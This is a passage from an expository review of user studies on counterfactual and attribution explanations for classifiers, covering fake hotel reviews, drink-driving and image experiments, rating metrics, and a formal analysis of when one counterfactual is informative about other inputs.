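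The two classifiers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with accuracies of 88% and 90%. People are right only around 60% of the time. The task is a good choice because participants who cannot spot fake reviews have few opinions of their own to confuse with the classifier's label. Such confusion would be more likely with film reviews, since almost anyone can recognise a hostile one.

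Arora and colleagues recruited 173 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, with about 25 in each of seven groups. Participants read a hotel review, forecast the classifier's label, and then saw the actual label and the classifier's confidence. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the label changed, without altering the stay it described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent a rude receptionist. Most groups also saw highlights on the words that an attribution method scored as influential in the 20 training reviews, but nobody saw highlights in the 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, which eased the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's participants had reported.

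Five of the groups worked with BERT, a 2018 language model that Arora and colleagues had trained further on hotel reviews. One group saw no explanations, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients, a method that computes each word's influence from the classifier's gradients. The other two groups saw explanations from a simpler model that imitated BERT.

| Explanation during training | Correct forecasts | Test reviews with label changed | Average fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
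| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Word weights plus a list of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved forecasts. LIME and integrated gradients did not help participants edit the test reviews either. Integrated gradients had helped during training, when participants could see the highlights, but the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed.

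Participants always forecast before they saw the explanation for each review, so Arora and colleagues pooled forecasts from the training and test reviews. The forecast column therefore includes guesses from the first minutes, before participants had learned anything, which would dilute any later improvement.

For the other two groups, the classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up one fixed weight per word. The highlights showed the exact weights, so the explanation was completely faithful, but forecasts were no better (54.5% with highlights, 53.1% without). On test reviews, participants who had seen the weights lowered the classifier's confidence by 3 points more than those who had not seen them. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level in their text, but their table of estimates marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with an interval that includes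 zero.

### Editing as a way of making counterfactuals

People who can freely edit a text and see the classifier's output already get much of what a counterfactual explanation would give them. If a participant removes a mention of her family from a review and the label changes from fake to genuine, she has made a valid counterfactual explanation with an edit she chose to test an idea. If the label stays the same, she still sees how much the classifier's confidence changed.

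Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so over 30 reviews each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts, far more than the handful of checked edits that participants wrote in the Polyjuice experiment. The group without highlights also saw the classifier's output for its edits, and its forecasts for BERT were right 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

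That figure is discouraging, but it is limited evidence about whether people can learn a classifier's behavior from edited pairs. Most of the edits did not change the label. Without highlights, participants changed it for only 15% of the training reviews, so they collected far fewer than 225 complete counterfactuals. As in the Polyjuice experiment, a program might also have chosen more informative edits. Every group in Arora and colleagues' experiment could edit, so accuracy without editing is unknown, and the experiment shows only what highlights add to editing. If editing already teaches people most of what they can learn, highlights can add little.

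### Explaining one review or the whole classifier

The explanation that did help was a global one, which describes regularities that hold across texts. LIME and integrated gradients give local explanations, which describe how the classifier treats a single text. The same word can therefore get a high score in one review and a low score in the next.

Arora and colleagues downloaded 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's label for each, and trained a linear model to reproduce those labels. This linear model, which they call a student, has one weight for each word and agreed with BERT on 88% of the downloaded reviews. One group of participants saw each review highlighted according to these weights. Another group saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

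Participants given the list changed the label of 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. In a regression adjusting for differences between sets of test reviews, the gain was 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The highlights alone gave a gain of 7.3 points, which was not significant at the 5% level.

The list may have helped more than the highlights because it offered words to insert, and not because it was a global explanation. Highlights can only mark words that are already in the review. About 18% of the words participants inserted into test reviews came from the list, although they could no longer see it. A list of insertable words compiled from local explanations might have helped as well.

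More importantly for forecasting, the group with the list had the lowest forecast accuracy of the five, at 55.7%, though not significantly so. Arora and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A person can change a label by knowing a few words that push the output in the right direction, but forecasting the label of a whole review requires weighing all the words that push either way. People can evidently learn to change labels without learning to forecast them, so an experiment that measures successful edits may show an improvement that does not carry over to forecasting.

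Participants did pay attention to the explanations. With LIME, 67% of the first substitutions in a review fell on the fifth of the words that LIME highlighted most strongly, a higher share than for any other method. Yet edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that integrated gradients or the imitation highlighted.

A user can memorise a global word list, but it gives her no idea what to expect from words that are not on it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a logistic regression on the same Chicago hotel reviews and found that "Chicago", "husband" and "luxury" count towards "fake", while "street", "river" and "bathroom" count towards "genuine". Qu and colleagues asked language models to guess at the patterns behind the words, and one guess was that writers of fake reviews like to mention prominent places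 and brands, perhaps because they repeat the hotel's full name.

Classifiers that used such patterns did better on reviews of hotels in other cities than one that used single words. However, the patterns could mislead users trying to predict the word-based classifier's labels. That classifier learned a weight for "Chicago" and may have learned nothing about "Houston". A user who believes that it treats all place names as signs of a fake review would expect it to label a review full of references to Houston "fake". She could be wrong because her rule, though it describes fake reviews better than the classifier's word weights do, is not the one the classifier uses.

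### Later experiments with people

Both experiments used technology that is now dated. Hase and Bansal explained a small recurrent network with counterfactuals made from random word swaps, and Arora and colleagues explained a logistic regression and BERT with attribution methods from 2016 and 2017. Language models now generate far more natural edits, and they often serve as the classifiers too. The null results would be more persuasive if others had replicated them with newer systems and more people.

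The closest replication of Hase and Bansal's forward test is *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), in which 241 university students and staff took a version of the test. The classifier decided whether an Amazon review was about chocolate bars. Participants saw one of three explanations: a list of typical product words found in the review, the five most influential words according to SHAP, or a short justification by GPT-3. Participants' accuracy fell by 3.4 points with the word list and by 0.5 with SHAP, and rose by 0.4 with GPT-3.

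These averages are much more precise than Hase and Bansal's. With 77 to 89 people in each group and standard deviations of 13 to 14 points, each has a margin of error of about 3 points. A gain of ten points is therefore very unlikely, at least on the ten reviews that everyone had to forecast. But explanations had little room to improve forecasts, because participants were right 70% to 76% of the time without them, and some kept judging the reviews by their own criteria even after repeated reminders to forecast the classifier's label. Some reviews were also close to the classifier's threshold. GPT-3 had no access to the classifier and wrote a plausible reason for whatever label it was given.

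The same participants ranked the three explanations by how well they conveyed the reasoning behind a label. On average, they ranked the word list first and SHAP last, even though the word list had the worst measured effect. This fits Hase and Bansal's finding that people cannot easily tell which explanations help them.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), who criticize Hase and Bansal's design, report a more hopeful result in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They argue that people cannot learn a classifier's behavior from a few examples and then forecast it without explanations, so participants instead predict the answer they themselves believe is right. They also object that the round without explanations always came first. The objection about missing explanations applies only to forward simulation, because Hase and Bansal's participants had explanations during the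 counterfactual test.

González and colleagues ran their own experiment with 123 people and two models that answer questions about a passage. One model was good. The other took the last word of the question and answered with its first occurrence in the passage. Without explanations, participants' answers matched this second model's only 16% of the time, even though they saw its answer after every question. When the ten words with the highest attribution scores were highlighted in each test passage, the figure rose to 58% or 69%, depending on the attribution method. For the good model, it rose from 45% to about 80%.

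So people can set aside their own beliefs when an explanation provides better evidence. But these highlights marked the words that most influenced where the model's answer began and ended, and participants could often pick the answer out of them. This shows that people can read an explanation of the item they are forecasting, but not that they could apply what they learned to a passage without highlights. A counterfactual explanation is useful for forecasting only if people can apply what they learn from it to another text.

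Other tests since then share this feature or are very small. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants judged 20 beer reviews and 20 news items without help, then forecast the classifier's labels with an explanation of each. *InterroLang* (2023) had six participants, four of whom were co-authors of the paper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test modelled on Hase and Bansal's, but applies it to a language model's explanations of its own behaviour.

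One experiment did find a large benefit from counterfactual explanations of text, although the system was not a classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces*, Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues (2022) studied a program that turns typed commands into actions in a simple virtual world. It could interpret the word "ball", for example, but not "circle". After each command, some participants saw the most similar wording that would have achieved their goal. Over the last 10 of 17 tasks, the program correctly interpreted 50.8% of these participants' commands, compared with 10.2% for people who received no explanations.

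Weaker explanations helped almost as much as counterfactuals. A second group saw the wording closest to their own that the program could parse, whether or not it achieved the goal, and reached 49.2%. A third group saw wordings that achieved the goal but were not chosen to resemble what they had typed, and reached 46.2%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from seeing commands in the program's own vocabulary. Tolkachev and colleagues' participants had a small, regular language to learn, and every example taught them some of it, whereas a sentiment classifier accepts any sentence and so has no set of valid commands for users to learn.

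None of these later experiments tested whether people shown program-written counterfactuals for a text classifier forecast its outputs on new edits better than people not shown them. A language model could replace the participants at little cost, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can answer using prior knowledge of the task instead of the explanations.

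## What people learn from counterfactuals about tables, games and images

In one experiment with tables and one with images, people who saw counterfactuals predicted a system's outputs about five percentage points more accurately than people who did not. Players of an online game also did better with some kinds of counterfactuals, but not with others. The experiments on text could easily have missed gains this small, so their weak results may be due to the number of participants as much as to the kind of data.

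### An app that judges drivers

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on SafeLimit, a simulated app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to the units of alcohol drunk, the duration of drinking, and the person's weight, gender and stomach fullness.

Participants first predicted the app's verdict on 40 training cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the verdicts on 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

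Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The counterfactual group's 4.6-point lead over the control group is statistically significant, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 8 points. Participants made each forecast before seeing the explanation for that case, so the lead reflects what they had learned from earlier cases. The control group saw the same cases with the same answers, so the lead is a fair measure of what a counterfactual adds to a labelled example.

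The counterfactual group's lead over the causal group was 2.2 points, which was not significant. A causal explanation includes the feature that mattered but not the value that would have changed the verdict, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the altered value. Participants could also answer "don't know" during training, so part of the gain might come from a greater willingness to guess.

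Warren and colleagues told SafeLimit's users which feature to consider in each test case, and selected only cases in which changing that feature alone would change the verdict. A reader of film reviews gets neither kind of help. Cases selected this way tend to lie near the limit, which may be why even the best group scored no higher than 64%.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used a similar alcohol app and an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people rated explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted the decisions on 16 new cases. Their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Every participant saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment does not show whether either kind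 was better than no explanation.

In a second experiment, participants decided for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical, and this time counterfactuals helped more than causal explanations. An explanation can evidently improve people's own decisions without improving their predictions of the app's decisions.

Celar and Byrne also ran two experiments in which the apps' decisions and explanations were wrong. People had judged more accurately about alcohol than about chemicals when the apps were right, but they judged less accurately about alcohol when the apps were wrong. They had probably relied on what they knew about drink-driving, which is misleading when the task is to predict an app's incorrect decisions. The same problem arises with film reviews whenever the classifier's label differs from the gold label.

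### Forecasts about edited pictures

Images, like text, have no short list of named features. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) studied a system that answers typed questions about photographs. Crowd workers saw a photograph, a question and the system's answer. Some also saw two edited copies of the photograph, with the system's answer for each. An image generator had painted over a different area in each copy to remove objects. All the workers then saw a new copy with another area painted over and predicted whether the answer would change.

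This is the form of counterfactual simulation that Hase and Bansal used, although some of the example edits did not change the answer. Participants who saw the examples scored 67.0%, compared with 61.3% for those who did not. Someone who always made the same prediction would score 50%.

The gain in accuracy depended on which area of the image the test edit removed. Alipour and colleagues had records of where people look when they answer each question. Accuracy rose by only 3 points (62.9% to 66.0%) when the test removed the area people look at most, by 8 points (54.2% to 62.5%) when it removed the area they look at least, and by 10 points for areas in between. The examples therefore helped most where people's own sense of what matters was unreliable, as supporters of counterfactual explanations would expect.

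In a second test, which required more generalization, participants predicted whether the system would correctly answer the same question about a different, unedited photograph. The groups differed in the two examples they saw beforehand.

| Examples shown | Forecasts correct when the system was right | Forecasts correct when the system was wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
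| Random photographs and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits based on where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits based on the system's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing any examples. Random examples raised the average by 4.3 points, and edits based on where people look added only 1.5 more. Each of these groups made about 5,600 forecasts. If every forecast were independent, the margin of error on the extra 1.5 points would be about 1.7 points. The actual margin is larger because each worker made 20 forecasts.

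The two most successful kinds of example also helped in different ways, which the averages don't show. Real photographs with a different answer made people more likely to expect the system to be correct, which improved their predictions when it was right and slightly worsened them when it was wrong. Only edits based on where people look made participants much better at anticipating failures. Edits based on the system's own attention values did worse than random examples. As in the Polyjuice experiment, the results depended heavily on who or what selected the edits.

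### Better play and better knowledge

The largest benefits come from a game that *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced to test counterfactuals on a subject nobody has prior beliefs about. Players choose a diet for a pack of aliens, with up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model computes how much the pack grows or shrinks. The model learned from data with a hidden rule. More leaves of one plant, up to five, make the pack grow faster, but only if the diet includes one or two leaves of a second plant. The other three plants have no effect.

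In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) had 161 people play 12 rounds and analysed the results of 158. After every second round, one group saw a slightly different diet that would have produced a better result (an upward counterfactual), and another saw one that would have produced a worse result (a downward counterfactual). A third group saw one of each, and a control group saw only its own past choices.

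Players who saw upward counterfactuals had significantly larger packs than the control group from round 4 onwards, and were ahead of every other group from round 8. Players who saw both upward and downward counterfactuals beat the control group over the last five rounds. Downward counterfactuals alone had no significant effect, even though they also give true information about the same model.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that upward counterfactuals motivate people because they match the goal of doing better. A simpler possible explanation is that the upward counterfactual is itself a better diet, so a player can copy it, or push the same change a little further, without working out the rule. A downward counterfactual only rules out one bad diet.

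After the game, players said which plants were relevant and which were not, and their answers were scored out of ten. The upward group averaged 6.6 and the downward group 5.2, a significant difference. But the control group averaged 6.7, although it had played worst. Kuhl and colleagues point out that many control players answered "I do not know" and that the analysis dropped those answers, so the 6.7 may describe only the most confident players. Upward counterfactuals improved play in this experiment, but there is little evidence that they taught people more about the model than playing without explanations did. Participants in Arora and colleagues' study likewise learned to change a classifier's label without learning to predict it.

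Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, adapted the game to let players influence how the program generated their counterfactuals. With one of the two generators tested, players performed better and understood more than a control group. Only 70 of the 101 recruits completed the experiment successfully.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether that kind of influence helps. At a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 64 students spent half an hour studying a classifier that took five numbers, named A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the label. The students could choose among ten data points and request counterfactuals, ten at a time, as often as they liked. One group used sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude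 it. The program set the sliders at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third.

The students then named the features that mattered, predicted labels for new data points, and picked the change most likely to reverse a label. Out of ten points, the group with sliders averaged 7.4, and the groups with random and fixed settings each averaged 7.7. Given the spread of scores and about 21 people in each group, the sliders are unlikely to have raised understanding by more than about two thirds of a point. The students with sliders explored more but also reported the most frustration.

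Every student saw counterfactuals, so we can't tell whether the scores above 7 were better than students would have achieved with ten labelled data points alone. All ten data points also had the same original label, so the students saw the label change in only one direction.

### Satisfaction is a separate result

These experiments also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings rarely matched the measured results. In Warren and colleagues' study, counterfactuals scored 27.8 out of 40 for satisfaction, causal explanations 22.8, and the control group's plain descriptions 25.9, yet the counterfactual and causal groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. Celar and Byrne's participants also rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but forecast no better with them.

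Counterfactuals can also improve performance without improving ratings. In Kuhl and colleagues' game, players with upward counterfactuals clearly did better, but they did not rate the explanations as clearer or more usable than other players did. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl called this one of the experiment's surprises, since even players who received no explanations gave similar ratings. In Karlsruhe, students with fixed settings were the most likely to say they understood the algorithm. They averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for those with sliders, although their test scores were much the same. Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings and forecasts on text, and these results show that the problem is not limited to text.

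*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven standard automatic metrics with people's ratings of counterfactuals. The metrics include the number of features changed, the distance from the original, and the distance from real training examples. In the study, 167 people judged 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

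Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with the combined rating (absolute value below 0.1). The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31. It compares a counterfactual's distance from training examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but their signs differed between datasets. Several metrics, including the number of changes, correlated negatively with ratings of the mushroom explanations, while the correlations for obesity were mostly positive.

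Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few changes in one dataset and fuller explanations in the other. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because 1 was the most favourable answer on the questionnaire and the paper does not describe reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. Either way, people's preferences differed between the datasets. Combining metrics did not help much. On average, even the best type of statistical model they tried estimated the rating of an unseen counterfactual less accurately than the mean rating did. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, though, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

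A metric could still matter for learning even if it doesn't match people's opinions. Liedeker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in an abstract setting, where people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. This result would count against methods that give up closeness to make a text read naturally if it also held for sentences, but nobody has shown that it does.

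Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, collected ratings on a wider range of qualities. They wrote 30 scenarios, some deliberately flawed, based on the output of programs that generate counterfactuals, and had 206 people rate each on eight scales. Nearly all the scales correlated with one another. People who found an explanation satisfying also tended to call it feasible, consistent and complete, which suggests that people form a general impression and apply it to every question.

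Understandability had the highest average, 4.8 out of 6, while satisfaction averaged 3.0, so people can understand an explanation well and still find it poor. The trust scale came closest to measuring a prediction, because respondents rated whether the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Average trust ratings for individual scenarios ranged from 1.4 to 5.3. But respondents had no way to learn how a model behaved across cases, so they presumably judged whether the advice would work in real life. For example, they would give a low rating to advice that a loan applicant become ten years younger, even if the model would approve the younger applicant.

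Domnich and colleagues then trained language models to predict the ratings, grouped into three levels, with up to 85% accuracy. Such a model could screen out explanations that people dislike with little effort. But it would not show which explanations improve people's forecasts, because the survey collected no forecasts to train it on.

### What may not carry over to text

Hase and Bansal's experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of about five points from no benefit. Warren and colleagues could detect a gain of that size because they had more than 40 people per group and 80 forecasts from each person. So the results on text do not by themselves show that counterfactuals work worse on text. Counterfactuals do not always help with tables either. Suffian and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2022) in which counterfactuals did not help people with prediction or diagnosis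 in a farming task or an abstract task.

Text is still likely to be harder. SafeLimit's five features took roughly a hundred different values in total across its test materials. A 20-word review has about 200,000 possible single-word replacements if each word has 10,000 substitutes. A counterfactual about one of SafeLimit's features therefore covers a far larger share of what a user might be asked than one about a single word in a review.

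Numbers also have an order, so one counterfactual can answer several questions. If John would have been under the limit with 3 units, he would also have been under it with 2. But knowing that replacing "liked" with "hated" changes a review's label does not tell a reader what "endured" would do. People may rank the three words by how favourable they sound, but the example does not show that the classifier ranks them the same way.

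Yet the order of numerical values did not make forecasting easy for Warren and colleagues' participants. They forecast better when asked about gender or stomach fullness than about units, weight or duration, and they improved between training and test only on those two features. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values matters more than whether a feature is numerical. Gender and stomach fullness each had two values, while duration had 60 and was among the hardest features. If so, words would be an extreme case. However, the pattern was similar in all three groups, so it reflects how easily people learn about a feature, with or without explanations.

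Features can interact in tables too. The alien game had one interaction, between two of the five plants, and even the upward group gave, on average, fewer than seven of the ten correct answers about relevance. In a sentence, almost any word can change the effect of another, as "not" does in "not funny".

Repeated feedback is a less convincing explanation of the difference. SafeLimit's users saw the right answer 40 times and the alien game's players saw 12 results, but Arora and colleagues' participants saw far more outputs and still predicted poorly. The alien game's feedback was easier to use because every result concerned the same five plants and players could try a small variation in the next round, whereas a new hotel review contains mostly new words.

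The picture experiment shows that people can benefit from counterfactuals that have no named features or numerical scale. But its clearest gain came from a narrow task, in which participants had just seen two areas removed from a photograph and then predicted the effect of removing another from the same photograph. An edit to a sentence can delete a word, replace it with any of thousands of others or negate the whole claim, so users may have to predict the effect of a different kind of edit from those they have seen.

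## How much one changed example reveals about other inputs

A valid counterfactual shows how the classifier labels the original text and the edited version. To predict the label of any other text, a user must assume something about how the classifier treats it. People often make such assumptions without noticing, and many of them are reasonable. But two classifiers can match on everything an explanation shows and still label another text differently.

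### Two classifiers that fit the same pair

Suppose a user sees that a classifier labels "slow but moving" positive and "slow but dull" negative. She also knows that the classifier adds up an intercept and a fixed weight for each word, and outputs "positive" when the total is above zero. Users normally know far less than this, but at least two very different classifiers still fit what she has seen. In both, every word not mentioned in the column heading has a weight of zero.

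| Text | Classifier A: intercept −0.5, "moving" +1.5 | Classifier B: intercept +0.5, "dull" −1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "slow but moving" | +1.0, positive | +0.5, positive |
| "slow but dull" | −0.5, negative | −1.0, negative |
| "slow but long" | −0.5, negative | +0.5, positive |

Classifier A labels a review negative unless it contains "moving". Classifier B labels a review positive unless it contains "dull". Replacing "moving" with "dull" can change the label from positive to negative under either classifier, so the user can't tell from this example whether removing "moving" or adding "dull" changed the label.

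Write $b$ for the intercept, $m$ for the weight of "moving" and $d$ for the weight of "dull". The pair establishes only that

$$b + m > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b + d < 0$$

The label of "slow but long" depends only on the sign of $b$. The pair gives no information about that sign, because any value of $b$ satisfies both conditions if $m$ is large enough and $d$ is low enough.

Showing the scores as well doesn't solve the problem. Classifier A scores the two displayed texts +1.0 and −0.5. A classifier with an intercept of +0.5 and weights of +0.5 for "moving" and −1.0 for "dull" produces the same two scores but labels "slow but long" positive.

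The pair is still of some use, because the two conditions together imply that $m$ is greater than $d$. If the user later finds a positive review containing "dull", she can be certain that replacing "dull" with "moving" will leave it positive. She can conclude this only because she knows that the weights are fixed and add up. A classifier that uses context might treat "dull" as praise when it follows "never".

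### Necessary words and sufficient words

Classifiers A and B illustrate Hase and Bansal's distinction between what is necessary for a label and what is sufficient. The word "moving" is necessary for a positive label from A, and "dull" is sufficient for a negative label from B.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses this distinction to sort counterfactual explanations into five types. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, which they call a credulous sufficient reason. It guarantees a new label only for one edited input.

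Their example is a program that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing. A user who saw this pair might wrongly conclude that the program always suggests the mountains for skiers, when on a mild day it suggests the cinema for them too.

Other types in the framework support much broader predictions. A sceptical sufficient reason is a set of new values that rules out the original label wherever those values appear, as "dull" does for classifier B. A sceptical necessary reason is a part of the input that changes the label no matter what replaces it, such as "moving" for classifier A.

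Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can supply either of these for every input and every classifier. When the friend likes reading and the day is freezing, for example, there is no sceptical necessary reason, because the suggestion remains the cinema if the day becomes mild, if the friend prefers climbing, or if the day becomes mild and the friend prefers skiing. Their framework assumes a fixed list of features, so applying it to text means treating each word position as a feature. Words with such strong guarantees are probably rare in real text classifiers, because many other words can alter their effect.

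### What users assume about nearby inputs

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set out the assumptions people are likely to make when they act on a counterfactual. They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The table lists the assumptions, with an equivalent for the film review.

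| Assumption | Loan applicant | Film review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity: more of the same change keeps the new label | A balance of $20,000 would also be enough | "Slow but dull and tedious" is also negative |
| Stability of the counterfactual: small changes to other features don't matter | $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34 | "Long but dull" is also negative |
| Stability around the input: the same change works for similar inputs | Similar applicants also need about $10,000 more | Replacing "moving" with "dull" also makes "long but moving" negative |

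Günther and colleagues argue that these assumptions are natural, but they leave the question of how often people make them to future user studies. The participant in Wu and colleagues' experiment who expected "find" to have the same effect as "play with" seems to have assumed stability.

The assumptions are safe if the decision boundary is simple and the counterfactual lies well inside a large region with the new label. Günther and colleagues contrast this with the complex boundary of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. In their example, the counterfactual raises the number of hours a person works, but raising it further brings back the original label. Monotonicity therefore fails even though the counterfactual is valid. The person who receives the counterfactual cannot tell which kind of boundary the classifier has.

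*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) pointed out that counterfactual explanations assume the model is monotonic and does not change over time, according to a summary in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). A text classifier's prediction can change even when an edit preserves the meaning, as in Wu and colleagues' example of "isn't" and "is not".

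Every forecast in the last column of the table is correct for both classifier A and classifier B, so a user could make all three assumptions, be right each time, and still not know how the classifier will label "slow but long". That text is one substitution away from both the positive original and the negative counterfactual, so assuming that nearby texts get the same label supports either label.

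### When a counterfactual is informative

How much a counterfactual conveys depends on what the user already knows about the classifier. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this precise. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of scoring functions that the user considers possible, where the sign of a function's score determines the label. Once she knows the score $f(x_0)$ of the original input, she can discard every function that gives a different score. A counterfactual $x_C$ lets her discard more:

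$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ gives } x_C \text{ and } x_0 \text{ different labels}\}$$

Discarding a few odd functions isn't enough to make an explanation informative. The remaining set must also be less flexible, which Günther and colleagues measure by its Rademacher complexity:

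$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n(\mathcal{F})$ of a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ measures how well the set can fit random labels. Each of $n$ randomly drawn inputs $x_i$ gets a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and $R_n(\mathcal{F})$ is how well the best function in the set matches those labels, averaged over many draws. If a set contains a function to match every possible pattern of coin tosses, knowing that the classifier belongs to it does not help predict the classifier's labels. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

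The main negative result concerns what Günther and colleagues call weak counterfactuals, which have a different label from the original but need not be the nearest such input. The inputs are lists of real numbers drawn from a distribution with a density, so each single input has probability zero. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all decision trees of any depth, all continuous functions or all differentiable functions, with scores between −1 and 1, then a weak counterfactual is never informative, whatever the value of $n$. Functions this flexible can match the labels of $n$ random inputs and one more input as well, so requiring them to give the counterfactual its known label does not restrict what they can do elsewhere.

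Weak counterfactuals do become informative if the user knows the classifier is simple. A decision tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, each of which assigns one score, so a tree of depth two has at most four. The original's known score takes up one leaf, which leaves three for other inputs, and the counterfactual's opposite label takes up another, which leaves two. Three random inputs that each need their own leaf can then have labels that no tree consistent with both the original and the counterfactual could produce. In general, the counterfactual is informative when the number of random inputs, $n$, is at least $2^K - 1$.

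A user can also predict the labels of inputs near a counterfactual if they know its score and the most the score can change per unit of distance. If that maximum is 0.1 and the counterfactual scores −0.3, every input less than 3 units from it must also be negative. If the counterfactual's score is just below zero, the guaranteed region is tiny, which is one reason near ties make prediction harder.

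A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label. It is informative even for the very flexible sets, because the user learns that every input closer to the original has the original label. But practical programs, including Hase and Bansal's, search for a nearby example without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

Even a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest may reveal little about other texts if distance is the number of replaced words. The guarantee means that no closer text gets a different label. When the counterfactual replaces one word, the only closer text is the original, so the user learns nothing new from the guarantee. When it replaces two words, the guarantee is much more useful, because the user learns that no single replacement, out of perhaps 200,000 for a short review, would have changed the label.

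Günther and colleagues do not study text, and texts don't have a density, but we can make a similar argument by counting. With $N$ possible texts and two labels, there are $2^N$ ways to label them. A valid counterfactual fixes two of the labels and leaves $2^{N-2}$ possibilities. Half of those give any third text a positive label. A user who considered all of them equally likely would have to guess, and each extra example would settle the label of only one more text.

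Real users expect a sentiment classifier to label most hostile reviews negative, and a reasonably accurate classifier usually does. An accurate classifier also need not be extremely complex. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers whose scores change smoothly, but they say it is unclear how simple a classifier must be for explanations to be useful in practice.

Informativeness is also a weak requirement. The pair of reviews rules out every word-adding classifier in which "dull" has a higher weight than "moving", but classifiers A and B both remain possible. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they do not consider how a person would use the information.

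### Examples that separate the rival classifiers

A user who has narrowed the possibilities to A and B needs only one more example to decide between them, but it must be one that A and B label differently. A second pair with the same substitution, "long but moving" and "long but dull", doesn't help, because A and B both label the first phrase positive and the second negative.

"Slow but long" does separate classifiers A and B, because it removes "moving" without adding "dull". A labels it negative and B labels it positive. "Dull but moving" also separates them, because it adds "dull" without removing "moving". A scores it +1.0 and B scores it −1.0.

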